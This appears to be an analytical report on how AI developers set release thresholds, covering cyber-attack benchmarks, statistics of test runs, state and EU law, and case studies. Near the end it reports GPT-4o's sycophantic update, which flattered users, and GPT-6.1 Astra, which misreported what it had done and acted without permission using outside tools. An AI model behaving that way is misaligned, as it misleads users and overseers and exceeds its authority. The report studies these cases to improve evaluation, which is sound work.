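| BountyBench, real flaws that companies paid people to find | At most 5 of 47 | Secondary measure |
| TLO, a simulated attack on a company network | 22 of 32 steps on average | Primary measure |

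They also rejected VulnLMP because too little information about it was public. Cybench shows how quickly a test can become too easy to be useful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of its puzzles in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55–60% later that year. Murray and colleagues had used Cybench in many of the questions they put to experts, so part of that work needs to be repeated with a harder test.

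In TLO, an AI agent has to carry out 32 steps in sequence to take over a simulated corporate network. The trigger is one complete attack. A developer would run the test a preset number of times, with the same supporting software and a budget of 100 million *tokens* (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes) per run. The developer would need stronger safeguards if the completion rate were "distinguishable from zero".

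| Model | Release | Average steps | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have crossed this threshold. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having reached its own "High" level and added safeguards, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview, a gap that a shared threshold would have closed.

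The average of 22 steps reported for both models is hard to reconcile with the number of runs each completed. If Mythos Preview finished six runs, its other four must have averaged only seven steps, compared with 19.5 for GPT-5.5's eight unfinished runs. An earlier evaluation of Mythos Preview found three completions in ten runs, and the average of 22 may come from those runs, while the count of six comes from newer ones. A validation report should take the average and the number of completed runs from the same set of runs.

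The screening also missed a form of saturation. An average of 22 steps out of 32 leaves room for improvement, but the threshold is a single completion, and Mythos Preview already completed most of its runs. The threshold will probably stop distinguishing between leading models, as the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test did. Anterola and colleagues propose higher levels for finding software flaws and for breaking into well-defended targets, but give no numbers for them.

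### The missing link to harm

The trigger doesn't follow from the harm model. For a model that never completes the attack, public access still adds an estimated $49.9 billion in harm, because most of the total comes from phishing, fraud and other common attacks. Anterola and colleagues use the same figures for those attacks whatever the TLO result. Going from zero completions to six in ten raises the total by only 36%. A limit of $1 billion would therefore have required safeguards for models well below this threshold.

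Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger doesn't depend on the dollar figures. They justify it on the grounds that no model before 2026 had completed the attack. This empirical prior shows that something new has happened, but not how much harm will follow. They considered a threshold such as a 5% completion rate but preferred "more than zero" because it is harder to dispute than a particular number.

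### One success or none

To keep the result from depending on one lucky run, Anterola and colleagues set the trigger to fire when the lower end of a *Clopper–Pearson interval* is above zero. The interval is a range for the true success rate that works for small samples. If the true rate were at the lower end, a result at least as high as the observed one would occur only 2.5% of the time. For GPT-5.5's two completions in ten, the interval runs from about 3% to 56%, so the trigger fires.

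But the lower end is above zero after any success. It is 0.25% for one completion in ten runs and 0.0025% for one in 1,000. Changing the confidence level can't bring it to zero, because a model with a true rate of zero would never complete the attack. The rule is therefore the same as "at least one completion", and the outcome still depends on a single run.

Luck can easily lead to a false pass. A model that completes the attack in 10% of runs over the long term will score zero out of ten 35% of the time:

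| True completion rate | Chance of no completions in 10 runs | Chance of no completions in 59 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 55% |
| 5% | 60% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 11% | Almost none |

Anterola and colleagues list the success rate of Opus 4.6 as below 5%, but with ten failures in ten runs, the upper bound at 95% confidence is 26%. The results don't clearly separate Opus 4.6 from GPT-5.5 either. GPT-5.5 had the only two completions in their 20 runs, which would happen about 24% of the time if both models had the same true rate. The evidence that Mythos Preview differs from Opus 4.6 is much stronger. Mythos Preview had six completions and Opus 4.6 had none, which would happen only about once in 185 times if their true rates were the same.

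Whether a model crosses the threshold depends on the number of runs as well as the model's ability. A model with a true rate of 1% crosses it 10% of the time in a test of ten runs and 63% of the time in a test of 100, so a shorter test is easier to pass, as with the regression gate. Anterola and colleagues want each developer to set the number of runs in advance but don't say what it should be.

### Repairing the rule

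The rule needs a threshold for the completion rate, which can be derived from the harm model. Under the model's assumptions, each percentage point of success against large companies adds $0.3 billion of harm a year if access is public. Limiting that part of the harm to $1 billion a year therefore gives a threshold of 3.3%. Uncertainty about the baseline alone widens this to a range of 1.7% to 17%, and the guesses about AI widen it further. Still, critics could dispute each assumption behind such a number, and new data could correct it.

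If the $1 billion is meant to cover every kind of cyberattack, the share for attacks on large companies has to be smaller. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* gives an example from American rocket launches, where regulators replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers with a combined limit of 100 in a million.

Once the developer has chosen a rate, say 5%, it can use both ends of the interval. It rules the ability out if the upper bound is below 5%, which takes 59 runs without a completion, and rules it in if the lower bound is above 5%, which takes three completions in ten runs. If the result is in between, the developer does more runs under a plan fixed in advance, with the stronger safeguards in place meanwhile. The ability would be ruled in for Mythos Preview and unresolved for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which is a fairer description of the evidence. A developer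 that did fewer runs would also find it harder to rule the ability out and so avoid the safeguards.

Under this repair, a model with a true rate of 1% would have a 45% chance of completing at least one of 59 runs and being falsely blocked. Allowing one completion in 93 runs reduces that chance to 24% while still ruling out a true rate of 5%. At 100 million tokens per run, though, 93 runs would use 9.3 billion tokens, compared with one billion for the original ten.

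The average number of steps completed can give an earlier warning without extra testing. Opus 4.6 never finished, but it got five steps further than Opus 4.5 had three months earlier. A developer could require more runs once the average passes, say, 16 steps.

More runs wouldn't correct for the fixed budget. Raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, so a model that never finishes within 100 million tokens might finish with a billion. A fixed budget makes companies' results comparable, but real attackers choose their own. The developer should therefore also run the test with the largest budget it thinks an attacker could afford. It should also use several simulated networks, because repeated runs on one network reveal little about how the model would perform on others.

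The completion rate in a simulation, however precisely measured, can differ from the success rate of real crime. Anterola and colleagues used 60% for both when calculating their total. They also multiplied together Murray and colleagues' estimates of the chance of success at each phase of a ransomware attack on smaller companies, which gave 8.4%. They present the sevenfold difference between the two figures as an open question.

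### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues tried the same approach for biological weapons and decided they couldn't justify a threshold. Cybercrime happens constantly, so researchers can compare estimates of attempts, success rates and damage with records. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that there are no usable records for any of the three. Experts can estimate a novice's chance of success at each stage, but nobody can check their answers against real attacks.

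The available tests are a further obstacle. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring the agent, enhancing it, preparing it for use, delivering it and evading detection. Written tests mostly cover planning and parts of enhancement, and leading models do very well on the planning questions. Trials with people come closer to covering all six stages, but only Anthropic runs them regularly, and outsiders can't repeat them. Anterola and colleagues found no unsaturated, independently validated test that covers every stage.

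Overall risk can be low even when results on planning are good, because an attacker has to succeed at every stage. If a novice has a 50% chance of planning an attack correctly, a 1% chance of preparing the agent, and is certain to succeed at the other stages, perfect advice on planning raises the overall chance only from 0.5% to 1%. But an attacker who can't obtain an agent one way may try another, so treating acquisition as a single attempt understates the risk. Automated laboratories and AI design tools may also make the physical work easier.

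Anterola and colleagues therefore describe only what a future threshold might look like. Experts would estimate how much AI raises the chance of success at each stage, and a simulation would combine the estimates. The threshold might be a doubling of the overall chance at the 90th percentile of the simulated results, with the increase concentrated in acquisition, preparation and delivery. The factor of two comes from Anthropic's trial with experts.

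A ratio fits poorly with the aim of starting from expected harm. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* recommends expressing added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% increase in deaths from shark attacks. Doubling a chance of one in a million and doubling a chance of one in 100 would both meet this threshold. To set an absolute limit, experts would also have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, which may be the hardest number to estimate.

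### Rate of progress for automated AI research

If AI systems took over much of the work of developing new AI, every other danger could grow faster than people could prepare for it. Anterola and colleagues based their threshold for this danger on the speed of progress, because there is no single route to harm that they could model. They took the threshold from what the companies had already accepted.

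OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. Anthropic's is twice the earlier rate, which Anterola and colleagues take as an average over a year. If "several months" means three, both thresholds imply 12 extra months of progress (four extra months per month for three months, or one per month for 12 months). Google DeepMind's wording, progress "substantially accelerating", is vague enough to fit either. The proposed threshold is therefore five times the earlier trend for at least three months.

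The proposal measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and can add new ones as old ones saturate. A new model's rate of progress is its gain in points over an earlier leading model from the same company, divided by the time between the two releases, which must be at least three months.

Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, compared with 145 for Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, or 2.66 times the baseline rate of 16.4 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is too low to cross the threshold. Crossing it would have required a gain of about 20 points in three months, more than the 16 points Anthropic gained over the baseline period of almost a year.

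A ratio of 2.66 is nevertheless above Anthropic's doubling. Sustained for 134 days, it amounts to about seven extra months of progress, compared with the 12 on which the two companies' thresholds agree. A company could keep up that pace for a year and gain far more than 12 extra months without ever reaching five times the trend. The proposed threshold catches short bursts but misses slower acceleration that adds up to more. A second threshold, on total extra progress, would catch that slower acceleration.

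Anterola and colleagues keep the baseline period fixed so that it can't drift, but the baseline rests on only two models, whose scores they read off a graph. If the gap between those two models' scores were three points larger, the ratio would fall from 2.66 to about 2.2.

The index also can't show why progress sped up. A company that bought much more computing power could cross the threshold without automating any research. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress may justify stronger safeguards whatever its cause. A company could also lower its measured rate by delaying a release, so they suggest that outside auditors may need to test models before release.

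## Thresholds taken from laws and regulators

Anterola and colleagues took their $1 billion limit from California law, which uses the figure for a different purpose. Developers who look to the law for a gate threshold often meet this problem, because the main laws on advanced AI contain few numbers and none is a passing score for a test. The laws instead require developers to set and explain their own thresholds.

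### What developers must write down

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. Providers can show that they comply by signing the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Under its safety and security chapter, a provider defines measurable tiers for each major risk, based on the model's capabilities, and decides which tiers are acceptable. At least one tier must lie above what the model has reached, which guards against the saturation that made the Virology Capabilities Test threshold useless.

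Providers must also leave a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later gains in a model's abilities and safeguards that fail. This margin works like a calibration laboratory's guard band, but the Code doesn't specify its size. Providers must reassess their frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to think the frameworks are inadequate.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers choose the acceptable level of risk themselves. Because they must choose it in advance, they can't quietly relax it when a release is due, though they can revise it for the next model.

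California acted first in the United States with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the law also requires them to be more open about how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. An analysis for the California State Assembly called this approach "very light-touch".

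The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follow California closely. Both require large developers to describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Developers must also review their frameworks every year and publish their reasons for any material change within 30 days. New York's wording is slightly stricter because it requires the description to be "in detail".

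| Law | What the developer must state about thresholds | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Measurable tiers, the tiers it accepts, and a safety margin | EU AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | How it defines and assesses them | State authorities | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, in detail | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
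| Illinois SB 315 | How it defines and assesses them | An independent auditor every year; the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

California's law is already in force. New York has delayed enforcement of its law until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Illinois's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that some duties, including the audit, begin a year later.

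### Enforcing a developer's own promises

In New York, the Attorney General can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about its safety practices, or doesn't follow its own framework. California also penalises developers that break their own frameworks. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) says it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines are also small relative to revenue. The threshold duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of that.

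These rules can make a voluntary threshold enforceable, but they also give developers a reason to be vague. A state lawyer can check whether a developer kept a promise in its framework to strengthen safeguards for any model that scores above 50% on a named test. If the framework describes the score only as "a useful reference point", the phrase Anthropic used in its Opus 4.5 card, the developer breaks no promise when a model exceeds the threshold. New York's requirement of detail may discourage such vagueness, depending on how strictly the state applies it.

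Outsiders may have trouble checking a precise threshold, because New York lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe the kind of information they removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

Illinois partly addresses this problem. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to require a yearly independent audit. Under the engrossed bill, the version that one chamber sent to the other, the auditor sees unredacted documents and can't have a financial interest in the developer. The developer can't make payment depend on the findings. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The developer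 then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

An auditor could therefore discover that a developer ignored its threshold or misreported a score. But the audit concerns compliance, and the law doesn't specify how strict a threshold has to be, so a developer that sets a lax threshold and follows it should pass.

### The billion-dollar definition

The three states define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

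Anterola and colleagues applied that figure to a whole year's extra cybercrime. The $12 billion they attribute to ransomware against large companies comes from 3,000 successful attacks at $4 million each, so none would be a catastrophe under the law unless hundreds of them formed one incident. Conversely, a $10 billion incident that happens once in 20 years meets the legal definition but adds only $500 million to the average annual harm, which is within an annual limit of $1 billion.

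The laws also count a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so attacks by a criminal gang that directs an AI system throughout would usually fall outside that part of the definition. Most of the crime in Anterola and colleagues' model involves this kind of human direction.

The definition also gives no probability. "Foreseeable and material" could mean a chance of one in 100 or much less. A developer can reasonably use $1 billion as a legislature's view of how much damage is catastrophic, but to set a threshold it still has to choose an acceptable probability and a time period, and it should present these as its own choices.

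### Computation decides who is regulated

The other prominent number in these laws is the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's duties apply above 10^25 operations. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) noted that this threshold covered all the leading models of the time and may change. The state laws apply above 10^26 operations and count later fine-tuning as well as the original training. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is therefore covered in the EU but not in New York.

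Under state laws, the duty to publish thresholds also depends on revenue. A company that trains a model above 10^26 operations but earns $400 million a year has to publish only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. This spares smaller companies the cost of a full framework, but revenue doesn't measure how dangerous their models are. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

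A fixed computation threshold also covers more models as training becomes cheaper. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Regulators may have to raise the threshold to keep the number of reports manageable, even if models just above the old threshold are no safer than before.

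Most experts see compute as a way to decide which models to examine. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 people from government, business, academia and civil society to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). On average, respondents agreed that a compute threshold alone shouldn't determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk (1.20). They agreed less strongly that it could be used to identify systems for further scrutiny (0.68), and respondents from private companies leaned slightly against that use.

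A validation report can therefore cite 10^26 operations to explain which laws apply to a model, but not as evidence that a model below that threshold is safe.

### A privacy threshold adopted by precedent

In health data, for example, developers can trace a regulatory number to a simple calculation. Before a drug company publishes clinical trial records, it has to make it hard for outsiders to identify the patients. The European Medicines Agency and Health Canada recommend a threshold of 0.09 for the probability that someone could match a record to the right person.

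The 0.09 threshold corresponds to a minimum group size of 11. Suppose an attacker knows a patient's age, sex and region, and 11 people in the data share all three. The attacker's chance of picking the right record is 1/11, or about 0.0909, which rounds to 0.09. Medicare, the US public health insurer, already withheld counts of ten people or fewer from its published tables, so 11 was a familiar minimum. Because 1/11 is slightly above 0.09, anyone who applies the threshold strictly needs a group of 12.

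The calculation shows what 0.09 means, but not why a group of 11 people is large enough. Other data holders have used groups of five, which give a threshold of 0.2, or groups of 20, which give 0.05. The argument for 0.09 is mainly precedent. Precedent is somewhat useful because it lets organisations compare their releases and regulators know what to expect, but it covers only the kind of measurement the threshold was first used for.

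It matters, for example, whether the threshold applies to each person or to the average. In a dataset of 1,000 people, 50 might each have a unique combination of age, sex and region, while the other 950 fall into groups of 25 who share one. The average chance of a correct match is then 0.088, which meets the threshold, yet an attacker could identify each of the 50 with certainty. A report that gives only "0.09" doesn't rule this out.

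Researchers later applied the 0.09 threshold to synthetic data, the artificial records that Pilgram's panel studied. Pilgram and colleagues caution that the thresholds agreed over decades may not apply directly to these records, because they concern *identity disclosure*, in which someone attaches the right name to a record. A synthetic record doesn't belong to anyone, so there may be no group of 11 to count. The panel preferred to measure whether an attacker could learn that a person was in the original data or infer something sensitive about them.

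The privacy threshold would be even less suitable for a chatbot that might leak personal data, because the threshold is based on an attacker making one guess about each person. If a chatbot leaked a record in 9% of independent attempts, someone who tried ten times would have a 61% chance of getting it at least once.

### A cut-off attributed to regulation

The 0.09 threshold at least appears in regulators' guidance, but some others are linked to regulation much more loosely. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) describes a protocol from an AI lab at the bank Santander for deciding which jobs to automate. It scores each job from 0 to 1 on four risks, one of which is regulatory exposure. If a job scores 0.70 or more on that risk, a person must supervise the AI.

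Rodríguez Arias and colleagues write that they calibrated the 0.70 threshold to regulatory requirements, citing the EU AI Act and European Banking Authority guidelines. The Act requires human oversight of certain decisions, and the guidelines require documented governance, but neither contains the number 0.70 or the scale it belongs to. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that the lab chose all its thresholds by internal consensus, without data on outcomes, and that the values aren't a regulatory floor.

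The protocol's formula can test the claim. The regulatory score is 0.4 times a score for consequences, plus 0.4 times a score for jurisdiction, plus 0.2 times a score for the cost of bringing back human oversight. The paper lists employment decisions among those for which the AI Act requires human oversight, so hiring decisions in Spain should reach 0.70.

Suppose the job gets the maximum score of 1 for both jurisdiction and cost. Even if it involves sensitive data, it scores only 0.11 for consequences, because the other two questions are about customers and credit. The total is 0.64, so the job passes the regulatory gate without human supervision. If the assessor counted job applicants as customers, the total would rise to 0.78 and the job would fail. The threshold therefore doesn't reliably reproduce the legal requirement that is supposed to justify it. Asking directly whether the law requires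 human oversight would work better, and the protocol already records the answer.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues also report that they could raise the deciding thresholds by at least 14% without changing the results for their example jobs. This shows that the examples they chose aren't close to 0.70, but gives no reason to prefer 0.70 to 0.60 or 0.80.

### How other industries derive their limits

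Regulators of older technologies can often connect a measurement to harm. For a food additive, toxicologists usually look for the highest daily dose that causes no observed harm in animals. Regulators then typically divide that dose by 100, with a factor of ten in case people are more sensitive than the animals and another because some people are more sensitive than others. If the dose is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the daily limit for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram.

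Drug regulators derive limits on impurities from an acceptable level of risk. For most impurities that might cause mutations, they allow 1.5 micrograms a day in a medicine that people take for life, which corresponds to an estimated one extra cancer in 100,000 patients. For treatments of a month or less, they allow 120 micrograms a day, because the total exposure is smaller and the risk stays roughly the same.

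Aviation and nuclear regulators also set limits on probability, such as the one-in-a-billion standard for aircraft failures. Engineers can support such small figures with component tests, long operating records and models of how failures combine.

AI developers have no comparable curve that relates a test score to deaths or financial losses. Respondents to Schuett and colleagues' survey gave moderate support to basing risk thresholds on those of other safety-critical industries (0.61), but they also agreed that such thresholds may not apply to AI (0.82). Both views are reasonable if developers copy the method behind those thresholds but not the numbers. A safety factor is the easiest part to copy. If users of earlier models typically achieved twice the success rate that the developer had measured before release, the developer could halve its threshold and state the reason. Others could then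 check the size of the safety margin, which the EU Code leaves unspecified.

### Who should choose the number

Schuett and colleagues also asked who should set thresholds:

| Who sets the thresholds | Average agreement (−2 to +2) |
|---|---|
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
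| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The last option was the least popular of all 98 statements, yet the laws in Europe and the three states come close to it. These laws add requirements for publication, oversight and sometimes an audit, but let the developer choose the number. Respondents worried about conflicts of interest (1.54) and about companies understating risks to stay within their thresholds (1.44). They wanted outsiders to be able to verify thresholds (1.56). They preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to the companies themselves (0.79) for checking whether a system exceeds a threshold, and Illinois's audit is a step towards that.

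The survey is better evidence of what specialists worry about than of which arrangement would work. Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people, mostly from a network of policy experts around the OECD, and fewer than half took part. They ran the survey in September and October 2024, after the EU had adopted the AI Act but before its Code of Practice or any of the three state laws existed. They acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Some respondents doubted that broad panels would have enough technical knowledge, and respondents supported input from the general public less strongly (0.66) than input from academics (1.43).

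According to Stelling and colleagues, a deeper problem with letting developers choose is that they rarely say how much risk they consider acceptable. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn largely from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Outsiders can see which safeguards a developer has chosen, but unless it states its risk tolerance, they can't tell whether those safeguards meet its own standard.

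The scores measure what companies wrote down, not what they do or how good their commitments are. The scoring also involves judgement, and one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, also led the work on the risk management framework that the criteria follow. But the finding on risk tolerance doesn't depend much on the scoring, because readers can check whether a framework contains a probability.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that capability thresholds are a workable compromise because nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. The survey supports that premise, since respondents agreed that the lack of reliable methods is a problem (an average of 1.23). They were evenly divided (an average of 0.00) on whether a developer should be strictly barred from releasing a system that exceeds a risk threshold.

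This is a good reason not to let a risk estimate decide a release by itself, but a weaker reason for leaving the tolerance unstated. Suppose a developer wrote that it would accept at most a one in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe. Nobody could measure that chance precisely, but critics could ask how the company's capability thresholds were meant to keep the risk within that limit, and they would notice if the company raised the limit to one in 1,000 in the next version of its framework. However, state law makes stating a figure somewhat risky. A company that puts one in its framework could face a penalty for exceeding it, while a competitor that promises only to keep risk "acceptable" would be much harder to hold to that promise.

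## The cost of error in each direction: GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra

After deciding how much risk to accept, a developer still has to decide what to do with a particular model whose safety is uncertain. The right choice depends on how likely the model is to be unsafe and how bad a false pass or a false block would be.

### When to hold a release

Let p be the probability that the system is unsafe, L the loss from releasing an unsafe system and B the loss from holding back a safe one. The expected loss is p × L from releasing the system and (1 − p) × B from holding it. Holding has the lower expected loss when p × L exceeds (1 − p) × B, which simplifies to p > B/(B + L). If L and B are equal, the developer should hold any system that is more likely to be unsafe than safe. If L is 99 times B, it should hold any system with more than a 1% chance of being unsafe.

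This 1% limit applies to p, not to the test score. Take the company that tests its chatbot with 200 prompts and requires 95% refusals. Suppose one in ten new versions has a true refusal rate of 93%, which the company considers unsafe, and the rest have a rate of 97%. A version that passes the test then has a 1.9% chance of being unsafe. This is above 1%, so if L is 99 times B, the company should hold even the versions that pass. Raising the threshold to 97% cuts this chance to 0.2% but also blocks 39% of the good versions. Over many releases, the stricter threshold reduces total losses only if a false pass is more than about 21 times as bad as a false block.

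### Who bears the costs

Developers seldom know L, because it depends on harm that hasn't happened. The estimates of extra cybercrime from AI, for example, varied severalfold depending on a few guesses. B is uncertain too, since it includes the benefits users miss out on and depends on what they can use instead. But a developer usually has a sales forecast to help estimate B and only an argument about L, so it can easily give B too much weight.

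The developer bears the lost sales when a safe model is held back, but users and other people bear much of the harm when an unsafe one is released. Suppose L is 99 times B, but the developer bears only a tenth of L. If it considers only its own losses, it will hold a model when the chance that it is unsafe exceeds 9.2%, instead of 1%. It would then release a model with a 5% chance of being unsafe, although the expected loss to everyone is about five times the expected loss from holding it. Fines and lawsuits reduce this gap by making the developer bear more of L. A developer can also underestimate B, because blocking a safe model hurts outsiders too, such as a patient who would have got useful advice from it.

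### Whether the harm can be undone

A developer can release a held model later, so a short hold loses much less than abandoning the model. Further testing is therefore worthwhile when the decision is close. With p at 1% and L at 99 times B, releasing and holding both have an expected loss of 0.99 B. A test that settled the question would be worth running if the combined loss from testing and delay were less than 0.99 B.

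A developer can also withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, which limits the harm to what happens before someone notices the problem. The developer can release the model to 1% of users first and expand if nothing goes wrong. A gradual release reduces the early benefits along with the early harm, so it doesn't change the ratio of L to B, but it provides evidence about p before most people are exposed.

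Gradual release works badly when the harm is irreversible. Nobody can recall a model that the public has downloaded, and one person who succeeds in building a biological weapon could cause a disaster. The risk also grows with the number of releases. If each of 50 releases has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is 39%. For such harms, a developer has good reason to set a fixed limit on the total probability rather than weigh each release's risk against its sales. Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4 fits this reasoning, because the company could remove the extra safeguards later if they proved unnecessary.

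### GPT-4o: good scores and a missing test

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The update made the model more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

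The offline tests, which run on fixed sets of questions before release, generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an *A/B test*, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update.

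None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and researchers were studying related problems. The tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users and answers about subjects such as suicide and health. The company also tested for deception and *hallucination* (stating false things as fact), but used those results more to track progress than to block releases. Raising the thresholds on the existing tests would therefore have done little to prevent this false pass.

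The A/B test was also a poor substitute for the missing test. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training reward signals, and its A/B tests included the same kind of rating as a measure. A model trained to earn approval will probably do well on that measure whether it has become more helpful or just more flattering.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and user trials over the expert testers. The cost formula supports him. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, and users already had a working version, so a week's delay would have done little harm. If a false pass would have done 20 times as much harm as the delay, OpenAI should have held the update at anything above a 4.8% chance of a serious problem. The testers' unease may well have justified an estimate that high.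 But OpenAI doesn't say how often testers felt the same about updates that turned out fine. If they were uneasy about most of those, their concern about this one was weak evidence.

After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the old version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours and couldn't undo any decisions people had already made on the new version's advice. Even a few days mattered because so many people used ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the problem, put the audience at 500 million people a week. If the update had seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them, it would have harmed 5,000 people.

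OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and improve its offline tests and user trials. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Most importantly, it committed to treating problems with honesty, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. That commitment should prevent some false passes, but it will also cause more false blocks, and OpenAI didn't say how much concern would be enough to block a launch.

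### GPT-6.1 Astra: a block that outsiders can't check

Seventeen months later, in late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had behaved worse in tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's report, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the reasons. The model was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it more often acted without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

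The new model was also better at finishing difficult tasks without help and gave up less often when it met an obstacle. Jain described a trade-off between staying within the permitted scope and avoiding this "laziness". An agent that asks permission at every step is safer but less useful, so a gate that counts only unauthorised actions would favour a model that barely acts.

#### The standard it missed

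Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The published accounts don't say what the bar was. According to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the original report didn't name the two tests on which the model had done worse.

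The comparison with GPT-6 Astra suggests that OpenAI used that model's scores as the minimum, though it could also have used a fixed limit that GPT-6 Astra happened to meet, or made an overall judgement without a number. In a note dated 22 September in GPT-6 Astra's system card, OpenAI said it had updated some of its alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as people intend, and had added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions. Readers can't tell which versions OpenAI used to judge GPT-6.1 Astra.

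#### The cost of holding it

The reports give no figure for the cost of cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, but several facts suggest it was moderate. OpenAI lost a possible highlight for its annual developer conference, which began the next day. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, and on 29 September *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price* (Wheatley, 2026) reported on GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper alternative. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI would reuse the base model for later versions of GPT-6, so it didn't lose all the work that had gone into the cancelled model.

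A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks past the planned October launch for a new top model. An agent that exceeds its authority can delete files or send messages that nobody can take back, so a delay of this length seems reasonable to avoid even a modest chance of widespread harm.

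#### Whether the block was right

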